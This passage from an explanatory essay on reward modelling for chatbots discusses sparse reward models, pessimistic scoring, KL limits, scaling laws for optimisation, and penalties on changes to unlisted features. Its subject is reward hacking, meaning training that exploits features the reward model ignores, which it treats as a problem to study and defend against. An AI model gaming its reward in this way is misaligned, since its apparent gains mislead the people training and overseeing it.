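When new comparisons are too expensive, the pessimistic method proposed by Zhu and colleagues can help by subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each score. If the data cover the best answers well enough, the resulting chatbot falls short of the best chatbot by at most about √(d/n).

A sparse fit can defeat this protection if the analyst calculates uncertainty only for the features that survived the penalty. The dropped features are then treated as certain to have zero weight, so training can change them without lowering the score. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, a margin of √52 standard errors over all 52 features is about 1.2 for the harmful shift. Subtracting it from the two-feature model's prediction of +0.9 gives a negative score, so training would avoid the shift. A harmless shift that raises only the strong features has a margin of about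 0.5 and still gets a positive score. By 2,000 comparisons, however, the margin for the harmful shift falls to about 0.9, which is no longer enough to prevent it, although an ℓ1 penalty set in the same way would still drop most of the weak features. Pessimism therefore works better when the analyst starts from a fit that keeps the small weights.

Companies also limit how far training can move a chatbot from its starting point. Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalties of this kind already act as a form of pessimism. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how large the limit should be. They model answers as having independent, normally distributed values with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain is at most

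$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pn)\}}$$

Here K is the chatbot's Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting point, n is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the bound. With ten times as many comparisons, K should therefore increase by at most 2.3. In best-of-N sampling, K is roughly log N − 1, so the number of candidate answers should grow no faster than the number of comparisons.

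Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (n). The best gain that smaller reward models achieved grew with √(log n). This curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation, while a straight line in n explained at most 57%. But the rule assumes that more comparisons improve the reward model on every feature. If the model can't represent the weak features, more comparisons won't fix that, and the limit shouldn't rise with n.

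A limit that is too tight wastes possible gains. Using a direct judge, Raychev and colleagues varied the penalty that keeps the writer close to its starting point. The weakest penalty they tried produced the highest peak gold rating, 1,122, compared with 357 for the strongest. In the example with the growing trade-off, stopping at g = 1 would forgo a quarter of the possible gain, and continuing to g = 4 would lose all of it. If the weak features fall by 0.3 per unit from the start, the only safe limit is no training.

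It would be better to limit only harmful changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if training leaves every ignored feature where it was, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. When an analyst has listed 2,048 features and the fit uses 92, the other 1,956 can still be measured, so the training objective can penalize changes to them. This penalty also blocks some useful changes, and it can't protect a quality that is missing from the list. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes an easier precaution for rubrics, which is to score a random selection of the criteria at each step. This makes any one criterion harder to exploit, but it doesn't add criteria that nobody wrote down.

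### When a sparse model is still the better choice

A sparse model often predicts better when comparisons are scarce, even if its assumption is false. In the example with 52 features, an unpenalised fit to all of them predicts better than a fit to the two strong ones only after about 580 comparisons. If the weak features' share of the variance were spread over 2,046 features instead of 50, the full fit would need about 24,000 comparisons to do so. Many projects that collect their own comparisons have fewer than that. They would do well to start with the sparse model and add heavily shrunken weights for the weak features if doing so improves predictions on unseen pairs.

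How the scores are used matters as much as the amount of data. Ranking existing answers, or picking the best of four, involves answers close to the ones people compared. Among these, the omitted features vary independently, so leaving them out only reduces accuracy somewhat. The loss is also limited if the weak features don't trade off against the strong ones.

A short list of weights is also easier to inspect. Movva and colleagues could find and reverse the dislike of refusals on LMArena because it was a single named feature. An equally harmful preference spread over 2,000 tiny weights would be much harder to notice. A company can train its chatbot on a dense reward model and fit a sparse one to the same comparisons for people to read. If the two models start to rank the chatbot's new answers differently, the weak features have probably begun to matter, and those answers are worth sending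 to annotators.
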